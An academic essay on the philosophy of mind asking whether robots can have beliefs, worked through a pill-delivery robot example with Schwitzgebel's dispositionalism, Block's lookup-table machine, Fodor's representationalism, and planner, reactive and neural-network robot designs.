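Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have certain experiences, as well as dispositions to behave, as part of believing, partly because this answers the objections that defeated behaviourism. Super-spartans, who suppress every sign of pain, still feel it and have a reason to hide it. Weather watchers have thoughts and feelings about the weather, and they don't act on them only because they cannot move. A human who perfectly acts out a belief still thinks and feels differently from someone who sincerely holds it.

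Schwitzgebel also thinks experience is part of what we care about when we say what people believe. If a friend says she likes your new partner, you want to know whether she privately thinks so too. He asks us to imagine someone who behaves in every way as if plaid dungarees were hideous but who, on seeing them, feels delight or hears only the sound of a trumpet. He expects we would be much less willing to say this person believes the dungarees are hideous.

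If he is right, a robot with no conscious experience could be at best an in-between believer, however much it behaved like a believer, because it would have many of the dispositions in the stereotype but none of the phenomenal ones. Here he differs from Dennett, who was willing to attribute beliefs to chess computers.

The trumpet example shows that having the wrong experiences can make us doubt that someone has a belief, but not that having *no* experiences would do the same. A robot that feels nothing when it finds the drawer empty has no feeling that conflicts with what it says. Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions about such cases probably differ. He also says he has no strong objection to a pragmatic defence of a purely behavioural view, because we often care more about what others do than about their inner lives.

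Including consciousness in the definition of belief also makes it much harder to find out whether a robot believes anything. The nurse needs to know this morning whether the robot has the right drawer, but Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree for a long time about which AI systems, if any, are conscious.

### Belief with an asterisk

This is why he introduced belief\*, which requires the behavioural dispositions and those cognitive dispositions that we can define through networks of behaviour, but no experience. He listed its conditions for language models, which only produce text, and then extended the idea to robots. The pill robot would meet them, for the belief\* that the pills are in the second drawer, if the following were true:

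- When a nurse asks where the pills are, it consistently says that they are in the second drawer.
- It often says so when their location bears on another question, such as which drawers a cleaner can empty.
- It rarely denies that they are there, claims not to know, or denies something that obviously follows, such as that the second drawer has something in it.
- When their location and its other beliefs\* together imply something that matters to what it is about to say or do, it commonly draws the conclusion, or at least gets into a state that makes it easier to do so later. If it also believes\* that the second drawer is locked and that the ward sister has the key, it works out that it needs to find her.
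- These dispositions are fairly stable, but they change if it gets new evidence, for example if somebody tells it that the pills have moved.

A robot should also act accordingly, by going to the second drawer when the pills are due. The robot that opens every drawer in turn might go there too, but it would fail the first condition. Words like "often" and "rarely" make the conditions vague, and Schwitzgebel considers this an advantage. Real people are inconsistent too, and we only need a description that is good enough for our purpose.

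His list doesn't cover wanting, but he thinks desires also have dispositional stereotypes. By analogy, the robot would want\* the patient to have the pills if it tended to look for another route when the corridor was blocked, to ask for help when it couldn't open the drawer, and to stop once the patient had taken them.

Krzysztof Posłajko is also a superficialist about when people should attribute beliefs, but he sets a higher standard. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, he describes a robot that is basically "a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba". It answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses its "beliefs" to pursue goals that someone else has set. He suspects that this isn't enough for us to attribute beliefs to it, because we cannot interpret the robot as having any plans or motives of its own. In people, beliefs interact with a much richer set of mental states.

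The pill robot might therefore have a belief\* by Schwitzgebel's standard without being a believer by Posłajko's. Posłajko is right that a belief should affect more than one narrow task, since otherwise a thermostat might count as a believer. It is less clear why the believer's motives have to be independent, since a sentry who only followed orders could still believe that the gate was locked.

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon drop the asterisk, because it is hard to pronounce and "the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer" is easy to say. They will speak loosely at first but eventually mean it literally, and asking whether the robot *really* believes it will seem like a philosopher's quibble. The word "believe" would then have changed its meaning, much as "computer" did, which once meant a person who did calculations. He doesn't claim that this would prove robots had been believers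 all along. People who still cared whether robots were conscious would need other words to discuss it.

### Does "because he believed it" name an inner cause?

Posłajko thinks that the ordinary concept of belief has two parts. We use surface evidence to decide whether someone has a belief, much as dispositionalists say. But we then tend to infer that a state stored inside them makes them act, which he thinks is probably a mistake. In his view, beliefs exist and we can truthfully attribute them, but they aren't a natural kind with shared properties for science to discover. He compares them to heads of state, who certainly exist but about whom there are few interesting general truths.

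Schwitzgebel finds both a causal and a non-causal strand in the ordinary concept of belief, and he considers dispositionalism one acceptable way to make that concept precise. Others doubt that ordinary speakers are committed to inner causes at all. In *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, Komorowska-Mach suggests that speakers only seem committed to them because of how everyday language works. We use nouns and clauses to sum up someone's whole perspective, which can make a belief sound like a separate object. Posłajko accepts much of this but maintains that people do go on to think of beliefs as stored states that stay inactive until something activates them.

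Posłajko's main evidence is how we use the word "because". He follows Frances Egan, who compared "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" with "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". The second sentence clearly gives a cause, and Egan saw no reason to read the first differently. Bantegnie replied that "because" doesn't always introduce a cause. For example, seven is prime because only one and itself divide it. Posłajko answers that this is a poor model for explaining actions. We can work out that seven is prime just by thinking, but someone who believes smoking is harming her may not quit.

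The fragile glass, which Schwitzgebel uses, is a better comparison. A fragile glass may never break, and a strong one may break if someone hits it hard enough. So if we say that a glass broke because it was fragile, we tell people that an ordinary knock was enough, which they could not have worked out just by thinking, but we don't tell them what made it fragile. Similarly, if the nurse says that the robot went to the second drawer because it believed the pills were there, she rules out other explanations, such as that it was trying each drawer in turn. She also implies that it would have gone elsewhere if it had believed the pills were elsewhere. Something inside the robot must explain this, but she doesn't have to mean that the belief is a single stored state.

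Donald Davidson raised a harder problem in 1963: someone can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. Suppose the robot's charger is next to the second drawer, its battery is low, the pills are due, and it goes to the drawer. Did it go there because it believed the pills were in the drawer, or because it believed the charger was beside it? A dispositionalist can usually answer by asking what the robot would have done if the pills or the charger had been somewhere else. But this won't help if either reason alone would have sent it to the same place. An engineer might still find in the log that the delivery routine, not the charging routine, had sent the command to the wheels. If we accept that as the answer, we are using "because" to pick out an inner cause, at least in this case. A strict dispositionalist would have to say that the question has no answer.

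## Could two robots behave alike in every situation and only one of them think?

If having a belief is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, two robots with the same dispositions must have the same beliefs, however different they are inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described an imaginary machine to refute the parallel claim about intelligence.

Block defended *psychologism*, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than others.

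### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block began by looking for the strongest behaviourist definition of intelligence. He started with the Turing Test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge spends, say, an hour exchanging typed messages with a person and a computer in other rooms. The computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

It is better to define intelligence as a *disposition* to pass a behavioural test than as actually passing it. A computer can have the disposition even if it fails on a particular day. If intelligence were just passing, the test could never give a wrong result, so a computer that failed because a fuse blew would not be intelligent, and one that passed by luck would be.

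Relying on a judge is also a problem, because an expert might recognise a truly intelligent machine by its odd style, and other judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore left the judge out. He granted, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists could define a "sensible" reply without using mental terms. Intelligence would then be the disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say, including things no judge would think of asking.

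But some intelligent systems aren't disposed to do this. A machine might play dumb because it believes that this is in its interest, and a paralysed person can't reply at all. Both still have the *capacity* to reply sensibly. Block explained the difference with two kinds of conditional:

- Disposition: if input *i* occurs, the system produces output *o*.
- Capacity: if the system is in internal state *s* and input *i* occurs, it produces output *o*.

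The state *s* might be wanting to answer, or simply having intact fuses. In Block's final version of the definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

He thought this version escaped the standard objections to behaviourism, including the one about perfect actors. It is hard to see how something could keep pretending to be intelligent, whatever anyone said to it, without being intelligent.

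### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's machine is supposed to behave just like a thinking robot without thinking. People can type only so fast and a keyboard has only so many keys, so the number of typed conversations that fit into an hour is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers who go through them all and record on tape those in which at least one party makes sense throughout.

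Suppose a nurse types "Where are the pills?" The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and types its second line, which might be "In the second drawer." If the nurse then types "Somebody has moved them", the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three lines so far, picks one and types its fourth line. It never works out what follows from the pills having moved.

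In a tidier version, the programmers write one reply to every possible opening remark, then one to everything the nurse could type next, and so on, so that the possible conversations branch like a tree. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.

Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone can type in an hour, so it is intelligent by the behaviourist's best definition. But Block thought it actually "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation.

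The machine differs from a robot that an operator steers from the basement. The operator has to see what is happening on the ward, so the robot has no capacity of its own to respond to it. Block compared such a robot to a two-way radio, which produces sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions. His programmers never receive the nurse's questions, because they finish the tape before she types them.

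### A robot that looks up its movements

To extend the argument from conversation to behaviour in general, Block needed a robot whose senses can receive only a finite number of different inputs. He imagined Martians who are very much like us, even in how they process information, but whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Their eyes give us no reason to think they aren't intelligent. Yet there are only finitely many series of a given length, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a suitable movement for each.

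Suppose the pill robot has a very poor camera with 100 cells, each either black or white, and reads it once a second. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures. The robot takes 60 pictures a minute, so there are (2¹⁰⁰)⁶⁰ = 2⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁶, possible one-minute sequences. The table needs a row for each, giving the next action for the wheels, gripper and loudspeaker. It also needs rows for all the shorter sequences, but these add almost nothing to the total. A table for an eight-hour shift would have about 10 to the power of 867,000 rows.

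In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, units far smaller than an atomic nucleus. If each row of the one-minute table took up only one of these units, the table would fill more than 10¹⁶²⁰ universes.

Most of these rows would never be needed, because most of the sequences look like television static. But even without them, the table would be too big to build. If only ten different pictures could follow any given picture, there would still be 10⁶⁰ possible one-minute sequences, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

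The table for typed conversation is no more practical. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, assuming 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each. McDermott restricted the judge mainly to common words and still counted about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages per turn. He gave the size of the whole tree, for about 50 exchanges, as 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, though by his own figures it should be 10¹⁸³⁵⁰.

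An ordinary robot could store everything its camera saw during that minute in 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. A short program could then search the record for the last drawer the pills went into. The table is enormous because it has a separate row for every possible history, even when a vast number of histories require the same movement.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The objection about size is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Descartes thought it practically impossible for a machine to have enough different organs to act in all the situations that reason can handle.

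Block replied that an imaginary machine is enough if the behaviourist is making a claim about the *concept* of intelligence. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, he agreed that the machine, which he called Aunt Bubbles and compared to a jukebox, is physically impossible. But if being intelligent just meant being able to pass the test, an unintelligent machine that could pass would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and could not exist under any laws of physics.

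The machine doesn't refute the narrower claim that, in our universe, anything that behaves like an intelligent being is intelligent. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses this point in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015). He calculated how much information space and time can hold and transmit, and concluded that a machine that had only memorised its answers could pass a Turing Test lasting a few seconds at most. So a nurse who watched the pill robot cope with a whole day of surprises could be sure that it wasn't looking up its movements in a complete table.

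Block could accept this, because it concerns the evidence for intelligence, and his question is what intelligence consists in.

He also suggested ways to make the machine less far-fetched. If matter is infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit into a space the size of a head. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. The machine might also include some of ELIZA's tricks, since real people get bored and change the subject. McDermott answers that such tricks would hardly shrink the table, and that anyone who found enough good ones would be doing research in artificial intelligence. This seems right, since the more shortcuts the programmers add, the less obvious it is that the result is unintelligent.

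Some lookup tables would be small enough to build. Block later considered a person who is nearly blind and can move little more than their eyelids, and who can respond in so few ways that an ordinary laptop could store them all. Block was arguing against a theory of conscious experience, but the example is also a problem for anyone who thinks that belief is just a pattern of actual responses. Considering capacities helps distinguish the person from the laptop. If doctors restored the person's sight and movement, they could talk about anything, but connecting a better camera and a loudspeaker would not add to the laptop's stored responses.

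Another response is to change the definition of intelligence. The artificial intelligence researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to keep search from growing exponentially. One could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly *by a method that avoids this growth*. Block reports that Dennett pressed this objection and said he accepted the amended definition.

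Block pointed out that the amendment concedes psychologism, because it puts a condition on internal processing. He also thought it might exclude people, whose brains may only postpone the explosion long enough to get by. The first point is more important here because Dennett otherwise held that a believer's internal workings matter only through the behaviour they produce, but the amendment would deny intelligence to a machine because of how it produces perfectly good behaviour.

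### How little Block claims

Block held that the intelligence his machine shows belongs to its programmers, but he did not think this was true of every machine. If engineers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he argued, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though the parents helped to produce it. He thought his machine was unintelligent because its processing was of the most elementary kind, not because it had programmers. It would be just as unintelligent if the same tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

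Critics could also say that Block is giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. Block replied with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays Black against one and White against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. Once we know this, we no longer take his play as a sign of intelligence. Block concluded that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for impressive performances that mislead us.

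The story supports less than he needed. If Jones had to play only one grandmaster, he would have no moves to copy, so he lacks the capacity to play well. Someone who knew what Jones would do in every situation could discover this without asking how he chose his moves. Jones is therefore more like the two-way radio than like Block's machine, which has the capacity but, according to Block, isn't intelligent. A behaviourist can accept that performances mislead us when we have seen too few of them.

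The charge of chauvinism is that Block refuses to call anything intelligent unless it works as we do. He had anticipated this with another story, about Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work quite differently from ours, as if an engineer had made different choices at every stage. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent.

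He claimed only that one kind of processing, looking up every response in a stored list, rules out intelligence, not that all intelligent beings must share one kind. He thought intelligence required a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admitted that he couldn't say much more about it. He compared himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it implies that paper clips are alive, and who can know the definition is wrong without having a better one.

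Finally, we might turn out to be such machines ourselves. Block wasn't sure what he would say if he became convinced of this. If "intelligent" refers to whatever goes on in people, he would have to admit that his machine was intelligent. But an atheist who turned out to be God would also have to admit that God existed, and that possibility is no reason to give up atheism. Block thought that common sense and psychology gave overwhelming evidence that people don't work by searching through recorded conversations.

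### Is the fault in what the machine says?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites beautiful love poetry but isn't composing it, because another man is whispering the lines to him.

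This is a good description of a machine whose programmers wrote all its answers. If the machine "tells" the nurse where the pills are, it is only repeating a line that somebody wrote in case she asked. A perfect recording of what the machine says, and a complete list of what it would say, would not show that somebody wrote the line. Ben-Yami's reply therefore works only if behaviour includes where the words come from, and a behaviourist who includes that is relying on the machine's history as well as its dispositions.

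The machine that arose by accident is a harder case for Ben-Yami, because nobody wrote its lines and so it isn't reciting anything. If it is as unintelligent as the original, as Block thought, the history of its words can't explain why. A defender of Ben-Yami could answer that its sounds aren't language, since nobody ever meant anything by them. But that would also need an argument, because the sounds themselves are just like speech.

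### Turning an intelligent program into a table

McDermott doubts that the machine is unintelligent. He thinks people are misled by imagining a clerk who looks things up without understanding them. The clerk corresponds to only one part of the machine, and we should compare a person with the whole system, including the table.

His main argument starts from an intelligent program and turns it into a table by small steps. A much simpler program shows how this works. Suppose the pill robot follows two rules:

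- When you see the pills go into a drawer, store the drawer's number.
- When the pills are due, go to the drawer whose number you have stored.

Suppose also that there are ten drawers and that the robot always sees the pills go into a drawer exactly twice before they are due, so there are 100 possible histories. We can replace the two rules with 100 instructions, such as "If you saw the pills go into the fifth drawer and then the second, go to the second." The robot does what it did before, but it no longer stores the number of the drawer where the pills are now.

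Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, often make small changes of this kind to save time. McDermott shows that the same methods would turn any program that could converse for an hour into an enormous table. No step changes the program's replies, and he sees no plausible point at which it would lose its mental states. So if the original program has beliefs, we can't assume that the table has none.

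The argument isn't decisive, because many small changes can add up to a large one. It also faces an objection that McDermott himself raises against a different kind of table. He refuses to consider a table written by people who imagine every conversation in advance, because it would merely pass on their thoughts after a delay. He says his own method avoids this because the transformation is mindless. But the compiler has to carry out a calculation to replace it with its result, so it must run the intelligent program through every possible conversation and write down the replies. If running that program involves thinking, the thinking happens while the compiler builds the table, and the finished machine may only be replaying the results.

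McDermott also makes a simpler and more persuasive point. Any computer that runs for a limited time can go through only a finite number of states, so a large enough table could *describe* everything it would do. The same table would describe both the ordinary pill robot and its lookup twin, so the existence of such a table doesn't show how a robot works. Block's conclusion applies only to a robot that actually looks up its responses in such a table.

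### From "not intelligent" to "has no beliefs"

Block's argument is about intelligence, and a conclusion about belief requires a further step. He says in a footnote that his machine has no mental states, but his main argument doesn't establish this. He mentions a plausible view on which being intelligent means having states such as beliefs and desires that change in certain ways in response to each other and to sensory input. On that view, something could fail to be intelligent either because it had no beliefs or because its beliefs didn't change in the right ways.

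To rule out the second possibility, we need to assume, reasonably, that a state is a belief only if it can interact with others in these ways. When the ordinary pill robot sees someone move the pills to the fourth drawer, it changes one entry in its memory, and this affects where it goes, what it tells the nurse and which drawer it says the cleaner can empty. The lookup robot has a separate row for each of these responses and no single entry that guides them all. If a technician altered one row, the robot would make one odd movement after one particular history and behave normally in every other case. A representationalist would take this as a good reason to deny that the lookup robot believes the pills are in the fourth drawer.

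A dispositionalist can accept that the lookup robot believes the pills are in the second drawer. In the small example, ten of the 100 instructions end with the robot going to that drawer. We could say that whenever the robot's history matches one of those ten, it believes the pills are there. The full table would have an unimaginably large but finite number of such instructions. McDermott calls this "behaviorist heaven", because every statement about the machine's beliefs is equivalent to a long list of alternatives about how it would behave. Schwitzgebel's placeholders for intermediate states seem to allow this, so the lookup robot could have that belief\*.

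This position is consistent, and the nurse could rely on the lookup robot just as she relies on the ordinary one. But anyone who holds it must accept that a machine that never draws a conclusion has as many beliefs\* as one that reasons all day.

Dispositionalists who dislike this result could point out that the two robots respond differently when a technician tampers with them. If those responses count as dispositions, the robots don't share all their dispositions, and dispositionalists need only count the ordinary robot as a believer. But how a robot responds when someone alters a memory entry or a row in a table is a fact about its inner workings. An account that used such facts to decide who has beliefs would no longer be based on outward behaviour alone.

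## Which internal states would count as a robot's beliefs and desires?

Representationalists think a believer needs a single entry that guides many different responses, which the lookup robot lacks. They have to explain what makes such an entry a belief and not just stored data.

### Fodor's account

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known explanation. In his view, the pill robot believes that the pills are in the second drawer if it contains a representation with that content and the representation plays the causal role distinctive of belief. Dennett's *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988) quotes Fodor's claim that the mind contains entities that are, like beliefs and desires, "both semantically evaluable and etiologically involved". These entities can be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or unsatisfied), and they help to cause what the believer does.

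Fodor thought that human representations are sentences in an inborn "language of thought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief explains the idea with an imaginary robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H₂O. When somebody asks what water is made of, the robot retrieves the sentence and uses it to answer. Fodor held that people think in much the same way.

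Storing a sentence isn't enough. If the pill robot's memory held a scanned copy of an old pharmacy manual, the robot would not thereby believe everything in the manual. It would have to use the sentences as beliefs are used. The encyclopedia lists four causal relations that philosophers often consider typical of belief, which for the pill robot would be roughly these:

- Seeing the pills in the second drawer, in good light, causes it to believe that they are there.
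- Considering other things it believes, such as that the pills are in either the second drawer or the fourth and that the fourth is empty, causes the same belief.
- As in the nurse's explanation, a belief about how to deliver the pills and a desire to do so together cause an intention.
- Believing that the pills are in the second drawer leads it to say so when it has reason to be sincere.

A desire can contain the same sentence as a belief. At eight o'clock, the robot might store "the patient has the pills" as something to bring about. Once it has delivered them, it might store the same sentence as something already true. Philosophers often describe this as moving a sentence from a "desire box" to a "belief box", where each box stands for a way of using the sentence rather than a place in the head.

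Fodor thought that a state's causal role makes it a belief, but that its content, such as being about pills, depends mainly on how its parts are connected to the world. Suppose the robot's camera activates the symbol PILLS when it sees pills, and sometimes when it sees a packet of mints. If the symbol meant whatever activated it, it would mean "pills or mints", and the robot could never mistake one for the other. Fodor's solution was that the symbol means only pills, since mints activate it only because pills do. If pills stopped activating it, mints would stop too, but if mints stopped, pills would still activate it.

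Dennett doubted that this account could work without bringing in purposes. Fodor required the link to hold when the perceiver is best placed to perceive the object, and it is hard to say where a camera is best placed without considering what it is for. Dennett also complained that Fodor made meaning too independent of use. On Fodor's account, a young child might have the full concept of a father as a male parent while failing every test of understanding it. Similarly, a robot could have a symbol that meant "pills" even if it did nothing sensible with pills. Fodor was willing to accept such consequences. He could add that the robot would still have no *beliefs* about pills until it used the symbol properly.

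### Does the psychology of belief need stored representations?

Fodor argued that our representations must have parts that we can recombine. Anyone who can think that the nurse is looking for the patient can normally also think that the patient is looking for the nurse. We should expect this if both thoughts are built from the same parts, but it would be surprising if they were separate states with nothing in common.

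In 2018, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum added evidence from experimental psychology. People sort a pack of cards faster and with fewer mistakes when they have to make a pile of spades and clubs than when they have to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although both piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the structure of the person's belief about the task, which in the second case contains "non-" twice. They think a dispositionalist can only report that the two beliefs dispose people to sort at different speeds.

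They also discuss an experiment on reasoning. Participants saw the sentence "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then a 3 that appeared too briefly for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. So the participants seem to have drawn the conclusion automatically from the form of the sentence.

Other evidence concerns how beliefs change. In a classic experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people turned knobs and then, for either $1 or $20, told others that this had been fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On the usual explanation, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but the people who got $1 felt uncomfortable about lying for so little, and they relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that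 beliefs are inner states with their own, often surprising laws, which psychologists can discover.

More generally, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, a disposition to go to the second drawer produces a trip only when some mental event sets it off, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could reply that the structure underlying the disposition causes the trip. But if that structure consists of representations, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the dispositionalist has conceded the point.

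Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that representationalists treat a cartoon sketch of the mind as if it were real. He asks which representation is supposed to cause an action. Someone who goes to the fridge for a beer believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there are at least three bottles in the fridge door, that there is some cheap lager in the usual place, and many similar things. He finds it absurd to suppose that exactly one of these beliefs, or exactly 37, made the person get up. He also asks which of these near-duplicates the person has stored, and how a representation that is either present or absent could account for people who only partly believe something.

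Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already answered versions of the last two objections. People store some beliefs and work out others when they need them, and working one out usually takes longer, so experimenters can in principle tell the two apart. As for partial belief, they suggest that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another. Geraldine would then believe both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't, and different situations would activate different beliefs. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also doubt that cases like hers favour dispositionalism.

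The question about the fridge is easier to answer for a robot than for people. If the pill robot stores its information as separate sentences, an engineer can check the log to see which ones the program retrieved before the robot set off. Schwitzgebel may be right that nothing so tidy happens in a human head, but that doesn't show that it can't happen in a machine.

By the same reasoning, the experiments on people may tell us little about robots. Schwitzgebel's reply that such work describes only human belief is especially effective against Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum because they want the laws of psychology to define what a belief is. One of their laws is that evidence against a belief causes discomfort. When a nurse tells the pill robot that the pills have moved, it changes the entry without feeling any discomfort. On a strict reading of their definition, the entry is therefore not a belief,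 even though it is fully explicit. They could keep only the laws about inference, but they would then need a reason for choosing those laws that doesn't rest on what is true of people.

Their evidence makes it likely that people's beliefs depend on structured representations, but a dispositionalist can accept this as an account of where people's dispositions come from. Examining how some robots work internally helps show what the disagreement means for robots.

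### Three ways to build the pill robot

Three pill robots might behave the same way one morning. Each put the pills in the second drawer yesterday, but a nurse has since moved them to the fourth. At eight o'clock each robot goes to the second drawer, finds it empty, asks where the pills are, and goes to the fourth drawer once the nurse answers.

The planner works like Shakey, a robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Shakey moved around a few rooms and pushed boxes. It kept a *world model*, a collection of logical sentences describing where things were, and used a planning program called STRIPS to decide what to do. STRIPS had a description of each action, which listed what must be true beforehand and which sentences to delete from the model and add to it afterwards. For the pill robot, "take the pills from drawer *d*" would require that the robot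 is at *d*, *d* is open and the pills are in *d*. It would delete "the pills are in *d*" from the model and add "the robot is holding the pills".

The morning goes like this:

1. Yesterday, after putting the pills away, the robot added "the pills are in drawer 2" to its model.
2. When the nurse moves them, nothing in the robot changes. The sentence is now false.
3. At eight o'clock, the program adopts the goal "the patient has the pills" and searches for a series of actions that would make it true. Since the model says that the pills are in drawer 2, the plan begins with a trip there.
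4. The camera shows an empty drawer, so the program deletes the sentence. The robot can no longer take the pills from drawer 2, and the plan fails.
5. The program makes a new plan, which begins with asking a nurse. When she answers, it adds "the pills are in drawer 4" and plans the rest of the delivery.

The sentence about drawer 2 plays the role of a belief at every step, including the step where it is false. The goal plays the role of a desire. If the robot learned at step 3 that the patient had already taken the pills, it would have nothing left to plan, because a sentence in its model would match the goal.

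The model need not consist of sentences. A robot that finds its way around a ward might well use a map. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, moving one object on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, whereas a system that stores those distances as separate sentences has to update each of them. But it is hard to show on a map that the pills are in either the second drawer or the fourth, which is easy to state in a sentence. Representationalists disagree about which format human beliefs have, and most could accept either in a robot.

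From the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built reactive robots, which had no central model of the world. Each had layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering about, that connected its sensors almost directly to its motors. Some layers could override others. Brooks thought the world is its own best model, so a robot should keep sensing it instead of maintaining a description of it.

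This works well for avoiding a trolley, because the robot can see the trolley. It works less well for finding the pills, because the second drawer looks the same from the outside whether or not the robot put pills in it yesterday. If the robot responds only to what it senses now, it has no reason to go to that drawer rather than another. Something must have changed yesterday, in the robot or on the ward, and the change must have lasted until this morning.

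The engineers could have the robot mark the pills' location on the ward instead of storing it internally. Whenever the robot closes a drawer on a packet of pills, it sticks a red tag to the front. At eight o'clock, a timer makes it steer towards red tags. When the nurse moves the pills without moving the tag, the robot goes to the wrong drawer. Seeing the empty drawer triggers it to remove the tag and ask for help, and hearing "drawer four" triggers it to drive to that drawer. Nothing inside this robot represents where the pills are while it waits on its dock. If someone had moved the tag along with the pills, it would have gone to the right drawer, while the planner would still have gone to the wrong one.

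The engineers could also put the change inside the robot by giving it a switch for each drawer. Seeing the pills go into the second drawer turns on switch 2, and at eight o'clock whichever switch is on steers the wheels. Brooks's robots did have small memories and timers like these, so a robot can store information about the past without a central model. But switch 2 only steers the wheels. If the engineers also wanted the robot to tell a cleaner which drawers were empty, they would have to connect the switches to its speech. The more such connections they added, the more the switches would resemble the central model that Brooks wanted to do without.

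**The trained network.** In this robot, a neural network turns camera images and sounds into movements and speech. Engineers trained it on many thousands of simulated deliveries, adjusting the strengths of its connections until the robot delivered the pills reliably. These strengths, or *weights*, are now fixed, but the network's *activations*, the numbers that pass through the connections, keep changing. The network feeds some activations back into itself, so they can carry information from one moment to the next.

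When this robot put the pills away yesterday, the images changed its activations, and some trace of that change lasted overnight. When the nurse moves the pills, the trace stays the same. At eight o'clock, the trace and the signal from the clock make the robot go to the second drawer. The sight of the empty drawer changes its activations again, and it asks where the pills are. The nurse's answer changes its activations once more, and it goes to the fourth drawer.

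The trace must carry information about the second drawer, or the robot could not have found its way there. But nobody wrote it, and it might not be a single state. One part of the network might control the wheels and another might answer nurses' questions, each with its own record of what happened yesterday.

An engineer could investigate this by training a second, smaller program to predict from the activations which drawer the pills went into. Researchers also use this technique, called probing, on language models. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain the information, but the robot might not use it. To test whether it does, the engineer could change the activations to the pattern that normally occurs after the pills go into the fourth drawer. If the robot then goes to the fourth drawer, tells a nurse that the pills are there and tells a cleaner that the second drawer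 is empty, a single state is guiding all three responses, as the sentence does in the planner. If only its route changes, the network is more like the set of switches.

So the planner has a state that functions as a belief. The robot with the tag has no such state, and the one with switches has at most a very limited version. Whether the trained network has one depends on what training produced, which engineers could not find out just by reading the training program.

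The network's desires are even harder to find. The engineers rewarded successful deliveries during training, but the robot receives no reward on the ward and may not contain anything that represents the patient having the pills. The reactive robot has only a timer that switches on a behaviour. It would set off at eight o'clock even if the patient had already taken the pills, unless someone had added another behaviour to stop it.

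### What a label in the code proves

Some robots have data structures that their programmers call "beliefs". Belief-desire-intention (BDI) software takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions are commitments that keep people from constantly reconsidering their plans. A typical BDI program has a store of beliefs about the world, a set of desires or goals, and a library of ready-made plans. It repeatedly takes in new events, finds the plans that could deal with them, commits to one as an intention, carries out the next step, and drops any intention that has become impossible.

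In a BDI robot that delivers pills, the belief store would contain "the pills are in drawer 2". When eight o'clock arrived, the program would treat it as an event, choose the delivery plan and fill in the drawer number from the belief store. An engineer might conclude too quickly from this that the robot has beliefs.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and then assumed that the programs understood something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested replacing them with meaningless ones like G0034, to see whether the researchers could still convince anybody that the programs understood anything. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles. He thought its name had caused a lot of needless excitement.

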